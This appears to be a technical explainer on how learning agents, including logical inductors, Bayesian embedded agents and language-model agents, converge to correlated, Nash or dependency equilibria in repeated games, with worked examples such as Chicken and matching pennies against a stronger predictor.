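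Play cycles through the six outcomes in which somebody gets 1, staying longer at an outcome each time it returns. When a player repeats one action for a long time, the average of their play since the start predicts their next action poorly. The outcome frequencies never come close to the only correlated equilibrium on those six outcomes, which gives each a probability of 1/6. Each player's expected payoff is 1/2 in that equilibrium, compared with 1/3 in the game's only Nash equilibrium.

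Calibration doesn't guarantee a Nash equilibrium. Foster and Vohra proved that in almost every game, some calibrated forecasts lead to any given correlated equilibrium. In one correlated equilibrium of Hawk and Dove, both players play Dove half the time, and one plays Hawk and the other Dove the rest of the time. The players can produce it by repeating a schedule of two rounds of Dove against Dove and one round of each mixed pairing. A player about to play Dove forecasts Dove with probability 2/3, and a player about to play Hawk forecasts Dove for certain. These forecasts are calibrated, and each action is a best response to its forecast.

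Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, reach the same set of equilibria without forecasts. Their players track regret, which is how much more they would have earned on average by playing action k whenever they played action j, if everyone else had acted the same. Play converges to the set of correlated equilibria exactly when every player's regrets tend to zero. Hart and Mas-Colell don't expect play to converge to Nash equilibrium, partly because all players see the same history, which can coordinate them as a mediator would.

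Regret is a causal measure because it holds the other players' actions fixed. Two players who cooperate forever in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each have a regret of 1 per round for not defecting. If evidential agents learn to cooperate, their play therefore stays permanently outside the set of correlated equilibria.

### Why the cells need blurred edges

Foster and Vohra's result requires calibrated forecasts, and no deterministic method can produce them for every possible sequence of events. Suppose it rains exactly on the days when the forecast chance of rain is below 50 per cent. The forecasts are then miscalibrated, because the frequency of rain is 100 per cent on those days and zero on the rest. Foster and Vohra avoid this problem by randomising the forecasts.

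A logical inductor avoids this problem by giving up the sharp boundary. The prices of sentences that are true exactly when their own price is below 50 cents settle near 50 cents, sometimes just above and sometimes just below. A sharp division at 50 cents would separate the true sentences from the false ones, but a trader whose orders change gradually with the price can't make that division, so the prices look right on average to that trader.

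*Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) applies the same idea to ordinary forecasts, replacing random calibrated forecasts with deterministic ones that meet a continuous version of calibration. Its players also respond continuously, so a small change in a forecast only slightly changes their choice probabilities. The forecasts then come to match those probabilities, and play is close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time. This result doesn't apply to an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate, because such an agent switches abruptly when two estimates cross.

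The proof for logical inductors divides the space of prices into fuzzy cells. Each cell assigns every price point a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which changes continuously with the prices. For example, prices near the border between two cells might count as 0.7 of a round for one cell and 0.3 of a round for the other. The cells meet these conditions:

- There are finitely many cells, and each is convex.
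- At every price point, the degrees of membership add up to 1.
- Two special cells cover prices whose total is clearly below or clearly above 1.
- Every other cell has a centre that is a genuine probability distribution, and extends only a small distance from it.

The prices are in the two special cells on only finitely many days, because an inductor's prices become coherent. In the other cells, calibration brings the frequency of each outcome close to its price at the cell's centre. This relies on the cells being convex, so that the average of the prices in a cell also lies in that cell.

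### Which actions drop out

Foster and Vohra assume that players best-respond. For an agent that compares a logical inductor's conditional expectations, this must be proved, because those expectations match the row calculation only in the long run and only where the market has learned enough. The companion post on lemmas contains the proof for an agent that also explores at a rate falling to zero.

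A rival leads an action by δ if the rival's lower value is δ above the action's upper value. When both row masses are positive, δ is the rival's conditional expected utility minus the action's. An action is an evidential best response exactly when no rival leads it.

**Lemma 3** concerns a cell in which an action is nowhere an evidential best response. Any price point where no rival does better than the action has zero membership in the cell. This follows almost directly from the definition of a best response, but the next proof uses it.

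**Lemma 4** gives the lead a minimum size. For a fixed ε, there is a single δ > 0 such that, at every point whose membership in the cell is at least ε, some rival leads the action by at least δ. The published proof shows that if the lead were tiny, a small price change could erase it without leaving the cell. A shorter argument uses limits. If the lead shrank towards zero along a sequence of these points, the sequence would have a limit point with membership of at least ε, and the action would be a best response there.

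**Lemma 5** shows that prices can't keep returning to a point where an action is clearly inferior but has a substantial price. Suppose there are n actions, the action's row mass is above a small level s, and a rival leads it by δ, which is much smaller than s. Suppose too that no point where the action is a best response lies within an L1 distance of 2(n − 1)s + δ/3. Then the prices enter a small ball around the point only finitely often. (A ball is the set of all price points within a given distance of its centre.)

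The proof supposes that the prices enter the ball infinitely often and considers two cases:

- If the leading rival's row mass is also at least s, the inductor learns accurate values for both actions, and the agent stops taking the inferior one there except to explore. But that action's price stays close to s or higher throughout the ball, so calibration requires the agent to keep taking it in a definite share of those rounds. This is a contradiction.
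- If every rival that leads by δ has a row mass below s, the inductor may not learn its value accurately. But some rival's worst outcome must then be better than the action's value anywhere in the ball. Otherwise, emptying or adjusting the rivals' rows would make the action a best response nearby. Exploration takes that rival infinitely often, so the inductor learns to value it at no less than its worst outcome. The agent again stops taking the inferior action, which leads to the same contradiction.

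The published version uses balls of radius δ/6 and relies on Lemma 1 to preserve a lead of δ/3 throughout each ball. But the bound printed in Lemma 1 omits the division by row mass, so the lead may vanish inside a ball of that size.

Shrinking the balls in proportion to the row mass fixes this. With a radius of sδ/3, the correct bound implies that the lead in the first case falls by at most (sδ/3)/s = δ/3, so at least 2δ/3 remains. The same radius works in the second case because the bound is used only for the inferior action, whose row mass is also above s.

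The rest of the proof still works after this repair because s is the same for the whole region. Finitely many balls of one size cover the region, so if the prices enter each ball finitely often, they enter the region finitely often. If each ball had to shrink with the row mass at its centre, with no minimum size, covering the region might take infinitely many balls, and this step would fail.

**Lemma 6** combines these results. Let C be a convex fuzzy cell and C(k) the membership of round k's prices in it. Either the cell contains a price point at which action a is an evidential best response, or

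(1/t) × the sum of C(k), over all rounds k ≤ t in which the agent takes a, tends to 0 as t grows.

If action *a* is not an evidential best response anywhere in the cell, the fraction of all rounds in which prices are in that cell and the agent takes *a* tends to zero. The agent may still take *a* there infinitely often, and it may take *a* more often when prices are elsewhere.

To prove this, let L be the fastest rate at which membership changes with the prices, and sort the rounds into three groups:

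- Rounds with membership below ε add at most ε to the average.
- In rounds where the row mass of a is below ε/L, calibration limits the long-run frequency of a to about ε/L.
- By Lemma 5, only finitely many rounds remain, and they add nothing in the long run.

The limit is therefore at most ε(1 + 1/L). Since ε can be as small as we like, the limit is zero.

### The result under subjective independence

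Lemma 6 takes the place of step 2 in Foster and Vohra's proof. Suppose the agent takes action a in a positive share of rounds. In nearly all of those rounds, the prices are in cells that contain a point at which a is an evidential best response. Write N(C) for the number of rounds spent in cell C, m(C) for the row mass of a at its centre, and f(C) for the forecast in row a there. The others' long-run frequencies, given that the agent takes a, are then approximately

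the sum of N(C) m(C) f(C) / the sum of N(C) m(C)

where both sums run over those cells. This is a weighted average of forecasts, as in step 3. Small price errors have a large effect on the forecast in a row with little mass, but the weights include the row mass, so those forecasts hardly count.

The original proof also assumes subjective independence, meaning that, in the limit, the agent's action carries no information about the others' actions. The evidential best response is then also the causal one, and the causal region is convex. The region therefore contains the average, which completes step 4. If the same is true of every player, every limit of the frequencies is a correlated equilibrium.

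One step of the proof is weaker than it looks, because the two kinds of best response coincide only when every row mass is positive. The agent in the earlier example is certain that the trams are running and that it will walk. The tram row is empty, so the rows count as proportional. Walking passes the evidential test under the rule of upper and lower values, although going to the stop would have ten times the payoff. The cell around this price point contains a point at which walking is a best response, so neither Lemma 6 nor the proof as written rules out that the agent walks forever.

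The proof needs a stricter form of independence, in which forecasts conditional on different actions approach each other even as the probability of some actions goes to zero. The post informally states the assumption this way. Exploration keeps supplying the market with evidence about each action's payoff, so the agent's estimates approach the causal values and the agent in effect becomes one of Foster and Vohra's players.

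### What fails without independence

If the forecasts in different rows don't converge, the others' frequencies are still an average of forecasts to which a was an evidential best response. But the set of such forecasts can be non-convex, so their average can lie outside it. In the toad example, eating the toad is a best response on both kinds of turn, but not eating is the best response to the frequencies over all turns. Long-run frequencies therefore needn't form a dependency equilibrium. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows that they needn't form a correlated equilibrium either.

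Phade and Anantharam (2018) met a similar obstacle in *Learning in Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Preferences*. Cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people depart from expected utility, replaces probabilities with uneven decision weights. Its equilibrium conditions are therefore no longer linear, and the set of correlated equilibria need not be convex. The paper gives a game in which play fails to converge to that set even though the players' forecasts are calibrated.

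They recover convergence by enlarging the set, letting the mediator send any private signal instead of only a recommended action. A player who takes the same action for two different reasons can then receive a different signal for each, so no one has to average the forecasts behind those reasons. The same idea would suit evidential agents, with the current price cell as the signal. Lemma 6 already shows that each agent nearly always takes an action that is a best response somewhere in that cell. The resulting set would describe the limit without assuming independence, but would exclude fewer outcomes.

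The scope of the 2018 result depends on how often independence holds. A commenter asked whether anyone could prove independence in a non-trivial case, such as perfectly symmetric players. The post offers no such proof and assumes that independence holds when an agent has at least about as much computing power as the others.

Symmetry makes the independence assumption harder to defend. Two copies of one deterministic program in mirror-image positions always make the same move, even when they explore, so each copy's action is perfect evidence about the other's. Independence is more plausible if neither player can foresee the other's exploration, as with the agent and its imitator in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They ended at mutual defection, the game's only correlated equilibrium.

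### Playing against a stronger predictor

The post itself gives a game in which independence fails. The agent plays matching pennies and wants a mismatch, but gets a small consolation prize if both coins show heads. With a prize of 0.1, its utilities are:

| | Predictor shows heads | Predictor shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent shows heads** | 0.1 | 1 |
| **Agent shows tails** | 1 | 0 |

The opponent gets 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. It is a much stronger inductor that can compute which action the agent values more, but can't predict when the agent will explore. In the only Nash equilibrium, the agent tosses a fair coin, the opponent plays heads about 53 per cent of the time, and the agent gets about 0.53 on average.

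The learning agent does much worse. If it chooses heads on purpose, the predictor expects this and the agent gets 0.1. If it explores tails while the predictor expects heads, it gets 1. So if the agent played tails only when exploring, it would estimate a higher payoff for tails than for heads and start choosing tails on purpose. But the predictor foresees those deliberate choices, so the agent gets 0 for them. Its estimate for tails falls until it is also 0.1, which happens when the agent plays tails nine times on purpose for every time it does so by exploring.

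If the agent explores tails in 0.1 per cent of rounds, the prices are approximately:

| | Predictor shows heads | Predictor shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent shows heads** | 0.99 | 0 |
| **Agent shows tails** | 0.001 | 0.009 |

Both actions are worth 0.1. As exploration becomes rarer, the bottom row approaches zero, and the agent shows heads in nearly every round. The result is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a correlated equilibrium, because the agent would get 1 by showing tails against a predictor that shows heads. The rows never become proportional, because the predictor almost certainly shows heads when the agent does, but only one time in ten when the agent shows tails.

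The outcome meets Spohn's definition of a dependency equilibrium. In the limit, both of the agent's actions are worth 0.1 and both of the predictor's are worth 1. An agent that chose by a coin toss the predictor couldn't foresee would get at least 0.5 on average, but this agent always takes the action with the higher estimate.

### Taking turns in Chicken

Even when the result is a correlated equilibrium, it may not be a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. With the payoffs of Hawk and Dove, a driver gets 7 for going straight while the other swerves, 2 for swerving while the other goes straight, 6 if both swerve, and 0 if both go straight and crash.

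The post imagines two inductors, each with a rich trader:

1. Agent A's trader forces down the estimated value of swerving on even days, so A goes straight on those days. Agent B's trader does the same on odd days.
2. Each agent learns the other's pattern, and swerves on the days when the other goes straight.
3. The traders eventually run out of money, but the pattern persists. An agent that explores by going straight on the wrong day crashes, which confirms that it should swerve.

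Each agent then goes straight half the time, while the other swerves. This is a correlated equilibrium, because an agent that goes straight gets 7 and would get 6 by swerving, and an agent that swerves gets 2 and would get 0 by going straight. It is also a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, but not of the single game, because the agents' choices aren't independent. Each agent averages 4.5, slightly less than the 4.67 it would get in the symmetric Nash equilibrium.

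The post presents this as an unproved and rather contrived sketch. A proof would have to show, among other things, that each agent learns the other's pattern before the rich traders lose their money. Still, the example suggests that correlated equilibrium isn't a needlessly weak target for the theorem. According to the post, some games probably also have a single Nash equilibrium that is unstable, so that any small departure gives players a reason to move further away.

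### Bayesian agents with beliefs about themselves

Meulemans and colleagues proved a convergence theorem that covers correlated beliefs. It builds on work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who showed in 1993 that ordinary Bayesian players in a repeated game come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if her prior gives positive probability to the way the game will actually go. Her forecasts of the whole future then converge to the truth.

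In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs match what actually happens. In the approximate version, the total variation distance between believed and actual play is at most ε. (This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event.)

The theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which every agent sees all the actions and knows its own payoffs. Suppose the agents' beliefs have a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, and every agent plays embedded best responses. Then for every ε above zero there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, their policies and beliefs form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game.

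The theorem doesn't need convexity because it never averages over different forecasts. It compares each agent's current beliefs with the play that follows, while the 2018 result concerns frequencies over the whole history. The theorem's conclusion is also weaker in one respect, since an agent's beliefs must match what happens but can be wrong about deviations it never makes.

The grain of truth assumption is hard to satisfy. If agent 1 widens its hypotheses to include agent 2's policy, agent 1's best policy may change. Agent 2 must then widen its own hypotheses, which may change its policy too. A logical inductor avoids this circularity because its definition only requires that no efficient trader can exploit it.

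Meulemans and colleagues resolve this circularity with a predictor that can reason consistently about universes in which agents use that same predictor. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) resolves it for ordinary Bayesian players by giving them all access to one reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. With this oracle, Nash equilibria arise in infinitely repeated games.

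Even with a grain of truth, the prior can decide whether agents cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same prior. Let mₖ be the prior probability that a policy drawn this way defects in the first k rounds if its opponent does too. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other agent is a copy is

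α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ)

A copy always makes the same move as the agent, while an independent player's move doesn't depend on the agent's. The probability that the opponent is a copy therefore equals the gap between two forecasts of the opponent cooperating, one conditional on the agent cooperating and the other on the agent defecting. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is better when this gap exceeds one half, which happens when α > mₖ/(1 + mₖ).

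For example, suppose mₖ is 0.6 after one round, 0.45 after two and 0.4 after three, and eventually levels off at 0.25. If α is 0.3, the probability of a copy is 0.49 after two rounds and 0.52 after three, so both agents defect three times and then cooperate forever. If α is 0.15, the probability never rises above 0.42, and they defect forever. The agents are copies in both cases, but two independent defectors would produce the same endless mutual defection, so experience needn't reveal that the agents are copies.

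Since Meulemans and colleagues prefer priors that favour short descriptions, they would set α high. They also prove that if all players have the same beliefs, their play approaches the play in an embedded equilibrium, where everyone evaluates deviations by the same method. But some subjective embedded equilibria produce play that no embedded equilibrium can produce.

The theory predicts even less when agents have to learn their payoffs and may see only part of what happens. Every set of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs, such as an untested belief that any departure from the policy would bring disaster.

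### Later results

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the independence assumption by using agents that test promises of high reward instead of pricing every action. They proved that these agents can converge to any individually rational correlated strategy profile, which roughly means any joint pattern of play that gives each player at least its security level. The theorem doesn't predict which pattern a given pair will reach.

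*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) shows that an agent built on a large language model eventually plays close to a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game if it predicts its opponents' next actions and best-responds one round at a time. To sustain equilibria that depend on future rewards or punishments, such as lasting cooperation, an agent also has to infer its opponents' strategies and plan ahead.

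Neither result proves that a logical inductor's forecasts become independent of its own action, or establishes what the 2018 agents converge to if the forecasts remain dependent on it. Like Foster and Vohra's theorem, the language-model result is about agents that best respond to a prediction of what their opponents will do. But its experiments, which range from the Prisoner's Dilemma to marketing games, use symmetric self-play, where an agent's own choice could be strong evidence about its opponent's.
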